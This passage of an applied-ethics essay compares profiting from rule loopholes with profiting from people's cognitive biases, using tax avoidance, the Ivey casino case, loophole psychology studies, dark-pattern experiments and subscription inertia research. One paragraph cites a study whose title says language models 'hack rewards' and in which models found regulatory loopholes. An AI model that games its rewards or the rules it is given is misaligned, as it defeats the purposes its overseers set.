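# Profiting from People's Cognitive Biases and Profiting from a System's Rules: Is There a Moral Difference?

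## The question and the terms it needs

Some people make or save money by finding gaps in rules, such as a tax loophole or a carelessly worded promotion. Others make money by setting up choices so that they benefit from predictable weaknesses in human judgement. Whether these practices differ morally is a question in applied ethics, and work by philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer-security researchers is relevant to it.

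Two invented cases involve the same video service, which gives anyone who joins a free first month and then charges $10 a month. Its terms do not prohibit former members from joining again. In the first case, Ana joins under her own name, then cancels and rejoins eleven times, watching for a year without paying. In the second, the service renews every membership without notice when the free month ends, and its managers know that many people forget to cancel.

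Ana gains from a weakness in the offer, while the service profits from weaknesses in its customers. The amounts can be the same. Ana avoids paying the $110 that a member who joined once and stayed for the year would owe, and a member who means to cancel but forgets until the year is out pays that amount. Yet many people would be amused by Ana and resent the service. A few would judge Ana more harshly, because she takes something she knows the company did not mean to give her, whereas the service published its terms and its customers accepted them.

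People may react differently to the two cases partly because Ana is one person and the service is a company, and people tend to judge a company more harshly than a person for the same act. Swapping the parties gives a rough check. A multinational that moves its profits through a tax loophole exploits rules, as Ana does, and few people smile at it. A piano teacher who keeps collecting a standing order from a family that stopped coming in March exploits forgetfulness, as the service does, and she would get little sympathy either. Dislike of companies probably explains some of the reaction to the video service, but the piano teacher's case suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

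### Hacks

The security researcher Bruce Schneier extended the word "hack" from computing to rules of every kind. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) defines a hack as "a clever, unintended exploitation of a system" that subverts the system's rules or norms at the expense of some other part of it, and also as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. His leading example is the tax code, which, like a program, takes in a year's financial information and produces the amount of tax owed. It also contains mistakes, as programs do, and only some of them can be exploited. A typo in the 2017 US tax law gave the families of dead service members surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier counts that as a bug but not as a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less.

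On this account, a hacker follows the rules but defeats their purpose, which is different from cheating. This fairly describes Ana, since the free month exists to let newcomers try the service. Calling something a hack does not imply blame. Schneier wrote in *The Big Idea* that hacks "aren't necessarily bad", because systems evolve through them. For example, ice hockey accepted the curved stick, while Formula One banned a six-wheeled car.

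Ana's case may not meet one part of the 2021 definition, because the managers could have anticipated a few serial rejoiners and left the loophole open because closing it would cost more than it saved. The looser wording associated with Schneier (2023), *A Hacker's Mind*, requires only that someone subvert a system's rules in unintended ways, so it covers her whether or not the managers anticipated this. In this broad sense, a hack is a use of a system that benefits the user and that the rules permit but the designers did not intend. Rule exploitation is gaining from the gap between what a system's rules allow and what they are for.

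### Cognitive biases

People often judge and decide by mental shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics. These shortcuts can produce systematic, predictable errors called cognitive biases, an idea that *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* traces to the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. Much of that research used logic and probability theory as the standard for what counts as an error. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* uses a standard closer to ordinary life, on which decision-making is rational when it is effective in achieving the person's own goals. That standard suits a moral question better, because a person may have a grievance if someone led her to pay for a thing she did not want, but not merely because she broke a rule of probability. For moral purposes, then, a cognitive bias is a predictable way in which human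 judgement departs from what the person's own aims and evidence support.

Inertia is the tendency to leave things as they are. For example, a man keeps paying for a gym he no longer visits because he keeps putting off cancelling. (Forgetting to cancel is a different failing, though companies that renew memberships without notice profit from both.) Psychologists study inertia through defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, which estimated the effect of defaults at 0.68 standard deviations, fairly large by the usual conventions. The true figure may be lower, because the meta-analysis pooled published studies and journals favour positive results. Researchers have suggested several explanations: switching takes effort, people often prefer things as they are, and people read the default as a recommendation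 from whoever set it. If the last explanation is right, some customers stick with a default because they trust the company's advice, not because they are lazy.

Framing is the effect of wording on choice when the facts stay the same. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than if she says that 10% die. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

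Scarcity makes people want things more. A shopper who is unsure about a jacket wants it once she reads on the tag that it is the last one, although the jacket is no warmer than before. Hurrying can be sensible if the tag is true and she meant to buy the jacket anyway, but wanting the jacket more because it is the last one is a bias.

Not every psychologist accepts that patterns like these are errors. Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected that Kahneman and Tversky judged people by too narrow a standard and set them artificial tasks. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* he disputes the evidence that framing effects, among other patterns, reveal systematic irrationality. He grants that people make mistakes, but he thinks behavioural economists build a case against the human mind and overlook flaws in institutions. If, for example, patients reasonably take a surgeon's choice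 of words as a hint about what she advises, they are responding to evidence, and a surgeon who chooses misleading words deceives them without exploiting any bias.

Bias exploitation means gaining by arranging a choice so that a known cognitive bias leads the person to choose as one wishes. The silent renewal fits that description, and so do many other designs. In 2022 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sorted the ways websites and apps shape choices into 21 practices, including defaults, framing and scarcity claims. The CMA's table, which the OECD has reproduced, marks eight of the 21 as usually or always harmful. These include "sludge", the practice of making something needlessly hard to do, but not defaults, framing or scarcity claims. The CMA's *Online choice architecture discussion paper* acknowledges that how choices are presented can nudge consumers towards better decisions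 as well as lead them astray.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Bioethicists, who have to decide when a patient's consent is valid, usually sort influence into rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King developed this scheme in 1986, and Blumenthal-Barby described its problems in *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012).

Rational persuasion is influencing someone by giving them reasons that one believes are good. The video service would be doing this if it sent members an honest list of the films it was about to add near the end of their free month. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, where a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply. The service would be coercing its members if it threatened to publish the viewing history of anyone who left. When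 the service silently renews a membership, it gives the member no reasons and makes no threats.

The remaining term is manipulation, which is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Its exact definition is in dispute. Faden, Beauchamp and King count everything between reason and irresistible threats as manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby objects that this is far too broad, because it would include a professor who offers her students extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who flatters his wife at the end of a bad day. She would replace the label with "nonargumentative influence" and judge each case by its effect on the person's autonomy and by the relationship between the parties.

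Most philosophers keep the word "manipulation" and look for what unites its clearest examples, which include guilt trips, nagging, gaslighting and exaggeration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their rival theories mostly explain manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will work. Whichever view is right, showing that silent renewal is neither persuasion nor coercion isn't enough to show that it is manipulation, because dressing up for a job interview is also neither, and hardly anyone calls that manipulative.

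### Two senses of "exploit"

*Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* defines exploitation in its most general and neutral sense as the extraction of benefits from some source. A farmer exploits a fertile valley in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) is about the moral sense, in which to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The entry gives the example of a chess player who exploits a weakness in his opponent's defence, which falls outside the moral sense because people don't condemn him for benefiting from that vulnerability.

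Some philosophers, such as Wood (1995) in *Exploitation*, draw the boundary elsewhere. Wood defines exploiting a person as making use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability. On this account, exploitation is not unjust by definition, though most people think it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. Wood suggests that playing on other people's weaknesses is typically competitive behaviour, and so is generally innocent only where competition is innocent. The chess player's game is a contest, in which both sides have knowingly agreed to try to beat each other within set limits. It is debatable whether subscribing to a video service resembles such a contest.

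The two senses of "exploit" make it easy to mistake a description for an accusation. "The service exploits inertia" can be a neutral report of how the video service makes money, while "the service exploits its customers" is normally a criticism. Wood draws the same distinction for exploitation films, which exploit the public's bad taste or morbid curiosity. He thinks it would be hyperbole to say that they also exploit the public. Anyone who moves from the first statement about the video service to the second must explain why the advantage is unfair. Showing that customers got something for their money does not rule out exploitation, because most philosophers accept that a transaction can benefit both sides and still be exploitative.

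### Four claims

An act is pro tanto wrong if there is a moral reason against it, even if other considerations outweigh that reason and justify the act. For example, breaking a promise to meet a friend is pro tanto wrong even when you break it to drive a stranger to hospital.

The complaint against businesses that profit from biases runs together at least four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

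**A mind is a different kind of target from a rule.** Schneier's 2021 account does not fit easily with this distinction, because it treats the brain as one more system open to hacking, optimised for life in small family groups in the East African highlands in 100,000 BCE and less well suited to modern New York or Delhi. The whistleblower Christopher Wylie draws the same parallel in a passage quoted in Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, saying that hackers look for weak points in a system and that cognitive biases are the weak points in a mind. Schneier's *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (2026) praises a scheme that divides cognition into five levels on the model of an IT system. The first reader to comment objected that comparisons between brains and computers tend to confuse more than they clarify. Even an exact parallel would concern only technique, and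 would leave open whether a person has a claim against being used in this way that a set of terms and conditions does not have.

A confidence trick is a fraud that wins the victim's trust and then uses it to get the victim to hand over money. Comparing businesses that exploit biases to con artists could mean that both work on the same biases, or that both commit the same wrong. Evidence that they work on the same biases is not yet evidence that they commit the same wrong.

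**It is manipulation and not marketing.** Aggressive marketing sells by insistence, emotion or exaggeration that buyers can recognise as selling. The claim assumes that a sales technique must be one or the other. Nagging challenges that assumption because it commonly counts as manipulation, yet its target can hardly fail to notice it.

**The profit motive makes it worse.** Exploitation does not require a selfish aim. Wood imagines a patriot who blackmails a collaborating official to bring down a puppet government, expecting to gain nothing and perhaps to die. The patriot still exploits the official. So if the profit motive matters, it must either add to an existing wrong or make an otherwise innocent act wrong. Suppose an engineer at the video service had set up the silent renewal as a prank and given the money to charity. The forgetful member would still have lost $110, and a defender of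 the claim has to explain why the prank is less bad.

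## How people profit from the rules of a system, and when that is wrong

Until 1998, British investors could cut their tax with a trick called bed and breakfasting. The UK taxes profit from selling shares but exempts a certain amount each year, which keeps small gains out of the tax system. Suppose the exemption is £5,000 and Ruth's shares gain £5,000 a year. If she sells after ten years, she makes £50,000 and pays tax on £45,000 of it. If she instead sells at the end of every tax year and buys the shares back the next morning, she still owns them for all but one night a year, but each year's profit falls within that year's exemption and she pays no tax.

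Most rule exploitation follows the same steps as Ruth's case. Parliament wanted to spare small gains from tax, but the rule it wrote didn't account for investors who sell shares only to buy them back. Ruth profited by doing something the rule permitted. Other people bore the cost, because the government had to raise the money elsewhere or spend less. Finally, the government fixed the rule. If an investor now buys the same shares back within 30 days, the tax office calculates her profit on the sale using the price she paid to buy them back, which usually leaves hardly any profit for the exemption to cover.

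What Ruth did is tax avoidance, which is lawful. Tax evasion, which is a crime, means hiding income or lying about it.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) had language models search old regulations for gaps that regulators later closed. It calls these repairs "patches", as in software. In one example, US securities law lets company insiders schedule share sales in advance, so that what they learn later cannot affect the timing. The exploit is to set up a schedule just before the company announces its results. The patch forbids insiders from setting one up while they hold inside information. Such patches often state a purpose that the original drafters thought too obvious to mention.

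Some schemes cost only the company that wrote the rule. Schneier describes how David Phillips noticed in 1999 that a food company was giving away airline miles with its products. Phillips bought about 12,000 of its cheapest pudding cups at 25 cents each. For roughly $3,000, he received more than a million miles and lifetime elite status with the airline, without breaking the law or the promotion's rules.

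### Whether the rule-maker can complain

Phillips has a good defence. The company chose the words of its offer, could have limited each customer to a hundred cups, and had lawyers to anticipate this. It also wanted to sell pudding, and he bought a lot of it. If the offer was too generous, the company's own drafting caused the loss, and it could withdraw the offer the next day. The same defence covers Ana, the serial rejoiner, as long as the video service can see what she is doing and change its terms.

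Tax avoiders use this defence too, and judges have often sympathised. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1934 that nobody has even a patriotic duty to increase their taxes. But in the same case he ruled against the taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory. She had created a company and dissolved it within days so that a transfer of shares to herself would count as a corporate "reorganization", which the law taxed lightly. Her steps matched the words of the statute, but Hand held that they were not what it meant by a reorganization, and the US Supreme Court agreed the next year. So even in law, following the words the rule-maker chose is not always a sufficient defence.

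Tax avoidance is morally objectionable for two reasons. First, Ruth shares the purpose of the taxes she avoids, since she uses the roads and hospitals they fund, and she relies on most other people not avoiding tax as she does. Second, most of the people who pay for her gain did not write the rule. A nurse whose tax is taken from her wages did not help draft the exemption and has no shares to sell overnight. If Parliament complained, Ruth might fairly reply that it could have worded the exemption better, but that is a poor answer to the nurse's complaint.

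Neither part of the objection applies strongly to Phillips. He and the food company had no shared project that his purchases undermined, and the loss fell on businesses that had themselves set the price of the miles. He would be harder to defend if the company had been a small bakery that could not survive the mistake, or if a charity had made the offer.

Rule-makers sometimes leave gaps knowingly. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) point out in *The letter versus the spirit of the law* that a parking officer can check a disabled-parking permit far more easily than a driver's health, so a workable rule has to refer to the permit even though some people will abuse it. A defender of loopholes could say that the rule-maker accepted this abuse in advance. The reply is that the rule-maker accepted it for the sake of disabled drivers, and a healthy driver who borrows a car with a permit takes a space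 from one of them. This reply seems right to me only when a disabled driver does lose a space.

### How people judge loopholes

Psychologists have tested how people react to someone who follows the letter of a request and ignores its point. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) began with a survey of 260 American parents, who reported on 425 children. About 60% of the children used loopholes or had in the past. One child, told to stop jumping on a couch, moved to the other couch. Those who used loopholes typically started at five or six, did it most at seven or eight and did it less at nine or ten.

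The researchers then gave 55 adults nine short stories in which a parent asks a child to do something. In each story the child obeyed, refused or found a loophole, for example by putting a tablet down on the table and continuing to watch it. The adults rated the likely consequences on a four-point scale. They expected a loophole to get the child into less trouble than a refusal, by about two-thirds of a point, and they expected the parent to find it funnier than refusing or obeying.

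Children learn to see this difference. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'* describes a later study by the same group, in which 108 children aged four to nine judged similar stories. The four-year-olds expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as open disobedience, while children aged five to eight expected it to bring less. Another 140 children tried to invent loopholes on the spot, and could do so reliably by age eight. According to the published abstract, *Learning Loopholes*, children also expect others to use loopholes more when the child and the parent want different things.

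The loopholes in these stories are mostly harmless, and people show less of this leniency when a loophole does harm. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 360 American adults to read 12 stories about neutral requests or 12 about moral ones. In one neutral story, Omar's housemate tells him not to bounce his ball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. In one moral story, Finn steals a package from a neighbour's porch, and when his friend tells him to put it back, he does, then takes a different one. Participants rated how much trouble each person would be in, from 0 to 10. In the neutral stories, they rated loopholes 1.1 points lower than refusals. In the moral stories, the gap was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and participants did not find the loopholes funny.

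In a second experiment, 150 adults chose whether the loophole or the refusal would bring more trouble. Most still chose the refusal. Based on the paper's regression figures, about 15% chose the loophole in the neutral stories and about 32% in the moral ones. The results did not support the researchers' suspicion that people might find moral loopholes even worse than defiance because using one could seem to treat a serious matter as a joke. The researchers could not say why the moral setting matters, but they suggest that harm may explain it.

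The experiments fit the contrast between Phillips and Ruth fairly well, since people tolerate the use of a loophole until someone gets hurt. But participants predicted how much trouble a person would get into, which is not quite the same as judging how wrong the act was. People separate these questions when researchers let them answer each one. Parece and colleagues cite Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), whose participants morally blamed people for breaking the spirit of a law while agreeing that those people had not broken the law itself.

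In the disabled-parking study by Garcia and colleagues, about 60 participants imagined parking in a disabled space. Thirty imagined being healthy and driving a car with a disabled licence plate, which the rule allowed. The others imagined being disabled and driving a friend's car without the plate, which the rule forbade. Of those who imagined being healthy, 80% said they had violated the rule's intention, but only 33% said they should get a ticket. Of those who imagined being disabled, 37% said they had violated its intention and 57% said they should get a ticket. Many people therefore think that using a loophole defeats the purpose of a rule but still don't want officials to punish it, perhaps because they want penalties to follow rules that everyone can read in advance.

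### Ivey v Genting

Gamblers and casinos have long disagreed about which ways of beating the house are fair. In blackjack, the cards already dealt stay out of play until the next shuffle, so a card counter keeps track of them to know roughly what is left. She bets more when many tens and aces remain, because the odds then move in her favour. In *R v Zalis* (1995), an Ontario judge held that a team of card counters had not cheated, although they had hidden their identities and signalled to one another. Arden (2016), in *Phillip Ivey v Genting Casinos UK Limited t/a Crockfords Club*, explained that the judge reached this decision because the players had not physically interfered with the game and had used only their own skill.

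Lady Justice Arden considered a harder case in the English Court of Appeal. In August 2012 Phillip Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million at Crockfords, a London casino, which refused to pay him. He had been playing Punto Banco, a form of baccarat that normally involves no skill. Gamblers bet on one of two positions, "player" or "banker". The croupier then deals cards face down to both positions from a holder called a shoe, and the position whose total is closer to nine wins. The casino has an edge of a little over 1%.

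Hughes (2017), in *Ivey (Appellant) v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords (Respondent)*, explained how Ivey's technique, edge-sorting, worked. The machine that cut the casino's cards left less than a millimetre more of the pattern showing along one long edge than along the other. A sharp-eyed gambler sitting near the shoe could see which edge of the next card was showing. Every card had the same flaw, so this was useful only if someone rotated all the sevens, eights and nines to point the opposite way from the rest. The gambler would then know before betting whether the next card was high and, since the first card always goes to "player", which position to back. Perfect play would replace the house's advantage with one of about 6.5% for the gambler, worth an average of nearly £9,700 a hand on a bet of £149,000.

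Crockfords never reused cards that a gambler had touched, so the croupier had to turn the cards. Ivey's partner, Cheung Yin Sun, asked the croupier in Cantonese to turn each card one way if Sun called it "good" and another way if she called it "not good". When the croupier asked what she meant, Sun said it was to change the luck, and Ivey said that anything to change the luck was fine with him. Casinos usually humour such requests because they profit when gamblers believe that a charm or ritual can beat the odds.

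For about 80 hands, the croupier turned the cards as Sun asked, and Ivey gained no advantage. Ivey then said he had won £40,000 with those cards and wanted to keep them. A machine shuffled them, which mattered because a person might have turned some of them round again. While the pair were still sorting the cards, a seven, eight or nine had come up on 8 of Ivey's 23 bets on "player". Over the next five shoes, 105 of his 127 bets on "player" were accurate. The next afternoon, a senior croupier told Ivey that the casino would replace the cards, and Ivey left when the shoe ran out.

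Ivey admitted all this in court. He called himself an "advantage player" and said that he and the casino were in a cat-and-mouse game, in which each side looked for an edge and had to protect itself. The flawed cards belonged to Crockfords, and its staff could have refused any of his requests. His lawyer added that the casino also tried to influence gamblers, with free drinks and screens showing the results of earlier hands, which suggest patterns that do not exist.

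Part of this defence is persuasive, since a casino that makes money from superstition is in a weak position to complain about a gambler who pretends to be superstitious. Arden accepted that such practices were open to criticism, but replied that gamblers can turn down a drink or ignore a screen, whereas Crockfords could not turn down a method of play it did not know about. Her judgment does not examine whether cognitive biases make the screens harder to ignore than she supposed. Lord Justice Tomlinson, who also dismissed Ivey's appeal, was surprised that the casino had never heard of edge-sorting. But he thought its naivety did not excuse Ivey, because one could also say that many victims of ordinary cheating should have been more careful.

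The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Ivey. Hughes, who gave the judgment, called his actions "a carefully planned and executed sting". Punto Banco depends on the cards being dealt at random and unknown to both sides. If Ivey had secretly rearranged the cards in the shoe himself, everyone would have called it cheating, and he achieved the same result through an unwitting croupier. Hughes allowed that it might not have been cheating if Ivey had only noticed that some cards had different backs and bet accordingly, but Ivey "took positive steps to fix the deck".

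Ivey went from using a flaw in the cards to tricking a person when Sun asked the croupier to turn the cards and gave luck as the reason. From then on, the scheme depended on the croupier's false belief that turning them made no difference. The trial judge found that she would have stopped the game at once if she had understood. Learning about the flaw had harmed nobody, and asking for a fresh shoe was an ordinary request. The judge considered even the show of superstition acceptable on its own, and compared it to a good poker player pretending to be a fool.

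The trial judge also believed Ivey when he said that he did not consider this cheating. Lady Justice Sharp, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, would have ruled for him on that basis. She thought cheating required dishonesty, and the legal test of dishonesty then depended partly on whether the person realised that others would call the act dishonest. The Supreme Court abandoned that part of the test. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the main objection was that it excused people more readily the further their standards fell below everyone else's. Ivey's sincerity may also make him less morally blameworthy, but the croupier was still unaware of what Ivey was doing.

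### The malingerer and the committee

Joel Rudinow's article *Manipulation* (1978) describes a case that includes both kinds of act. A malingerer, someone who fakes illness, wants to get into a psychiatric ward. He deceives a police officer, but he doesn't need to deceive the psychiatrist, because he can use the hospital's own rules to get admitted. Suppose that the psychiatrist knows he is faking and still has to admit him.

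Like the croupier, the officer can complain that someone gave him a false belief and used what he did because of it. The psychiatrist is more like a tax inspector who knows exactly what Ruth is doing and must accept her return. Yet it seems odd to say that the malingerer used only a rule in the second case, because a rule has no effect until somebody applies it, and he got the psychiatrist to act against his own medical judgement.

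Philosophers have had trouble stating the difference because each obvious way of drawing it misclassifies some cases. One idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the political theorist Alan Ware, is that people are manipulated when they do not know or understand how someone is influencing them. This covers the officer and the croupier and excludes the psychiatrist, but it also excludes guilt trips, which people usually notice and still call manipulative. Rudinow's own definition covers influence that works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, so it matters whether the psychiatrist's respect for hospital rules is a weakness. If it is, anyone who gets an official to apply an awkward rule is a manipulator. Otherwise, Rudinow needs to explain which traits count as weaknesses.

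Another approach is to ask whether the scheme would still work if the other person knew about it. The malingerer's scheme would still work if the psychiatrist knew, but not if the officer did, and Ivey's would not work if the croupier knew. Unfortunately, card counting also fails this test, since a casino that spots a counter can change the game or ask her to leave. Unlike Ivey, the counter gives the croupier no false reason to do anything, though she does hide what she knows. But a bluffing poker player gives his opponents false reasons too, and he wrongs nobody, presumably because they have agreed to a game that includes bluffing.

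The political scientist William Riker studied people who win without deceiving anyone. He coined the word "heresthetic" for structuring a situation so that one wins, often by controlling which options people vote on and in what order, and he collected examples in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). Suppose a committee of three can afford to repair the roof, repair the lift or replant the garden, but only one of these. Ben prefers the roof, then the lift, then the garden. Carla prefers the lift, then the garden, then the roof. Dev prefers the garden, then the roof, then the lift. Two members prefer the roof to the lift, two prefer the lift to the garden, and two prefer the garden to the roof, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If Ben is the chair, he can get the roof repaired by holding the first vote between the lift and the garden. The lift wins that vote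 and then loses to the roof.

Ben gains from both a gap in the rules and Carla's short-sightedness. He has told no lies and followed the rules of majority voting, but his plan works only if Carla votes for her favourite in the first round without thinking ahead. If she anticipated the outcome, she would vote for the garden, which would then beat the roof, her least favourite option. It is hard to say how much of Ben's success he owes to the rules and how much to Carla's mistake.

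## How businesses profit from cognitive biases, and how much they gain

Ben's plan for the roof would have failed if Carla had thought ahead. A business with thousands of customers runs less of a risk, because it only needs to estimate how many of them will make a mistake, not which ones.

Bias exploitation usually has four parts: a mental shortcut that serves people well most of the time, a cue that triggers it where it misleads them, the choice that follows, and someone who keeps the gain. In the video service's silent renewal, the shortcut is inertia. Few people have time to review every standing payment each month, and most of those payments are for things they still want, such as electricity. The cue is the unannounced switch from free to paid. Nothing prompts the member to decide, so she does nothing and is charged for another month, and the service keeps her $10.

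Suppose 1,000 people take the free month. Of these, 200 would say no if the service asked whether they wanted to start paying, but they forget to cancel for an average of four months. At $10 a month, they bring in 200 × 4 × $10 = $8,000. A reminder email on the 28th day would cost almost nothing to send and would eliminate much of that income.

Fees revealed late in checkout take advantage of buyers' limited attention. Someone comparing concert tickets looks at the most prominent number, which is a quick and reliable method if sellers display full prices. But if a site lists a seat at $100 and adds a compulsory $20 fee on the last page, she has already picked the seat and told a friend about it by the time she sees the full price. To find out whether another seat is cheaper, she would have to go through the checkout again. Many people pay the fee instead, and the site keeps the extra $20.

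A false countdown uses scarcity to rush customers, since deciding fast makes sense when an offer is about to end. A hotel site displays a clock with nine minutes left, although the price will be the same tomorrow and the clock restarts whenever someone reloads the page. The customer books without looking elsewhere. But the clock is also a lie, and a customer who believed it may have reasoned well from false information. Silent renewal can work without any false statement, so it is the better test of whether exploiting a bias is wrong in itself.

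Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not make if they understood them or could easily refuse. Arunesh Mathur and his co-authors found dark patterns on 11.1% of the websites they studied, and more often on popular sites, according to The Regulatory Review's *Dark Patterns Cannot Stay in the Dark* (2022).

### Experiments on fees and dark patterns

In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment on StubHub, a ticket resale website, involving several million people. Some users saw the full price from the start, while others saw the fees only after selecting a ticket. Those who saw the fees later spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase, according to a summary of the work on the Deceptive Patterns website.

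Some of the extra revenue from showing fees late came from people who would otherwise not have bought a ticket, and some from people who bought a better one. When StubHub showed fees early, buyers' choice of cheaper seats accounted for at least 28% of the revenue it lost. One reason may be that a percentage fee widens the price gap between seats. With a 20% fee, seats listed at $100 and $150 really cost $120 and $180, so the better seat looks $50 more expensive when it is $60 more expensive. Late fees also made prices hard to compare, according to records of users' clicks.

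In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz told a representative sample of Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan. The researchers randomly assigned them to a plain interface, one with mild dark patterns or one with aggressive ones. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed that their own money was at stake, though the researchers never took any and explained the deception afterwards. People who saw the aggressive version were roughly four times as likely to subscribe as those who saw the plain one, and many did so without meaning to.

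This is strong evidence that interfaces can produce sales, but the experiment measured only how many people signed up. A company's profit also depends on how long they stay. Participants never received a bank statement showing the charge, and if they had, some would presumably have noticed it and cancelled.

Later researchers have tried similar designs in other settings. Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Dark patterns in online shopping*, found that every dark pattern they tested increased impulse buying, but they used a hypothetical shop with one product. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a more realistic setting, having people install a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie-consent banners they saw while browsing. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind one more click raised acceptance most, while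 purely visual changes had less effect.

The extra click may be so effective because people overlook the hidden options, which would be a failure of attention. Or they may not care much about cookies and reasonably decline to spend even a second on them. The company gets the same consent either way, but only the people who overlooked the options have made a mistake.

### Subscriptions

A subscription normally continues if the subscriber does nothing, but when the bank card on file expires, the service stops unless the subscriber provides the new card's details. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used this change to study ten large American subscription services, with data from a payment card network on more than 600,000 subscriptions. The average service lost about 2 of every 100 original subscribers in an ordinary month, and about 8 a month around the time of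 a card replacement.

The economists then estimated how long people would have stayed if they had reconsidered every month. In their model, a subscriber decides whether to cancel in the months when they pay attention, and keeps paying by default in the others. They estimated that subscribers paid attention in 18% of months on average, and that this raised revenue by an average of 87% compared with full attention. A company with that increase collects $187 instead of $100, so nearly half its revenue comes from inattention. The increase ranged from 14% to 230% across services. For the service with the largest increase, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months and would have lasted 3.9 with full attention.

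Besides forgetting, subscribers may knowingly keep paying because they find cancelling too much trouble. Einav and colleagues built a second model on that assumption. It fitted the data about as well as the first for half of the services and gave an average revenue gain of 120%. They think inattention probably matters more, but their data can't separate the two causes. They also estimated that making subscribers choose again every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue.

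Both models take the initial subscribers as given, which leaves out anyone who sees an automatically renewing offer and stays away. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) set out to count these people through an experiment with 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. The newspaper offered each reader a two- or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. For some readers, the trial became a full-price subscription unless they cancelled, while for the rest it ended unless they chose to renew.

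Automatic renewal cut the number of readers who took any subscription during the trial period by 35%. But those who did subscribe tended to stay, so soon after the trial, subscription rates were 20% to 38% higher in the groups with automatic renewal. This lead shrank, and after a year their rates were lower than those of the other groups. Over 20 months, the newspaper gained 23% fewer subscribers by offering automatic renewal, largely because many readers put off by the offer never came back to take out an ordinary subscription.

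The newspaper could easily have missed this if it had looked only at readers who took the trial, whose conversion rate was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal. Companies may therefore overestimate what they earn from inertia, and the $8,000 in the video-service example may be too high. If silent renewal deterred people there at the same rate, the service would have had about 1,540 trial users without it, instead of 1,000. Silent renewal would then lose the service money overall if at least 67 of the missing 540 would at some point have paid for a year's membership. This assumes that people know about the renewal before they join, as the newspaper's readers evidently did.

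Miller and colleagues estimate that about half of readers are prone to inertia, with an 81% to 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they want to end. They estimate that 83% to 92% of these readers know this and accept an automatically renewing trial only if it seems worth the risk. So at most about one reader in nine is prone to inertia without knowing it, but these unaware readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted the automatically renewing offer as among readers in general.

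This weakens a common defence of silent renewal, that customers know what they are signing. Most people offered the contract may understand it, but those who do often decline it, so people who don't understand it make up a larger share of those who sign.

### Whether knowing about a trick helps

According to *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, the main reply to new laws from sceptics of regulation is that shoppers who care enough will protect themselves. The newspaper experiment gives this view some support, since many readers foresaw their own inertia and refused the offer.

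In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Doublet and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people and found that most knew manipulative designs could influence them online, but concluded that this awareness did not enable people to resist. *All in one stroke?* (2021), which draws on the same survey, reports that people with greater general awareness did not rate their own chance of being influenced any lower. People who could spot more of these designs did think themselves less at risk, though we can't tell from a survey whether they were more skilled or only more confident.

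An earlier version of the study by Blake and colleagues reports that fees shown late in the purchase continued to affect StubHub customers after their first purchase, including experienced users. Someone who has bought tickets before surely knows that the site adds fees, but she doesn't know the exact amount when she is choosing a seat, and working it out for every seat takes effort.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider when people have to use what they know about themselves. A reader at a paywall can use it once, before agreeing to anything, and then forget about it. A subscriber who relies on remembering to cancel has to use it on the right day, and a ticket buyer has to use it on every listing. Warning people about biases therefore probably protects them best where they can walk away early and easily, and would do little for the 200 trial users who already intend to cancel.

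### Amazon Prime

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and video streaming. The FTC alleged that the option to buy without joining Prime was often harder to find at checkout, and that some purchase buttons did not make clear that they also signed the customer up for a recurring subscription. To decline Prime, a customer might have to press a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping."

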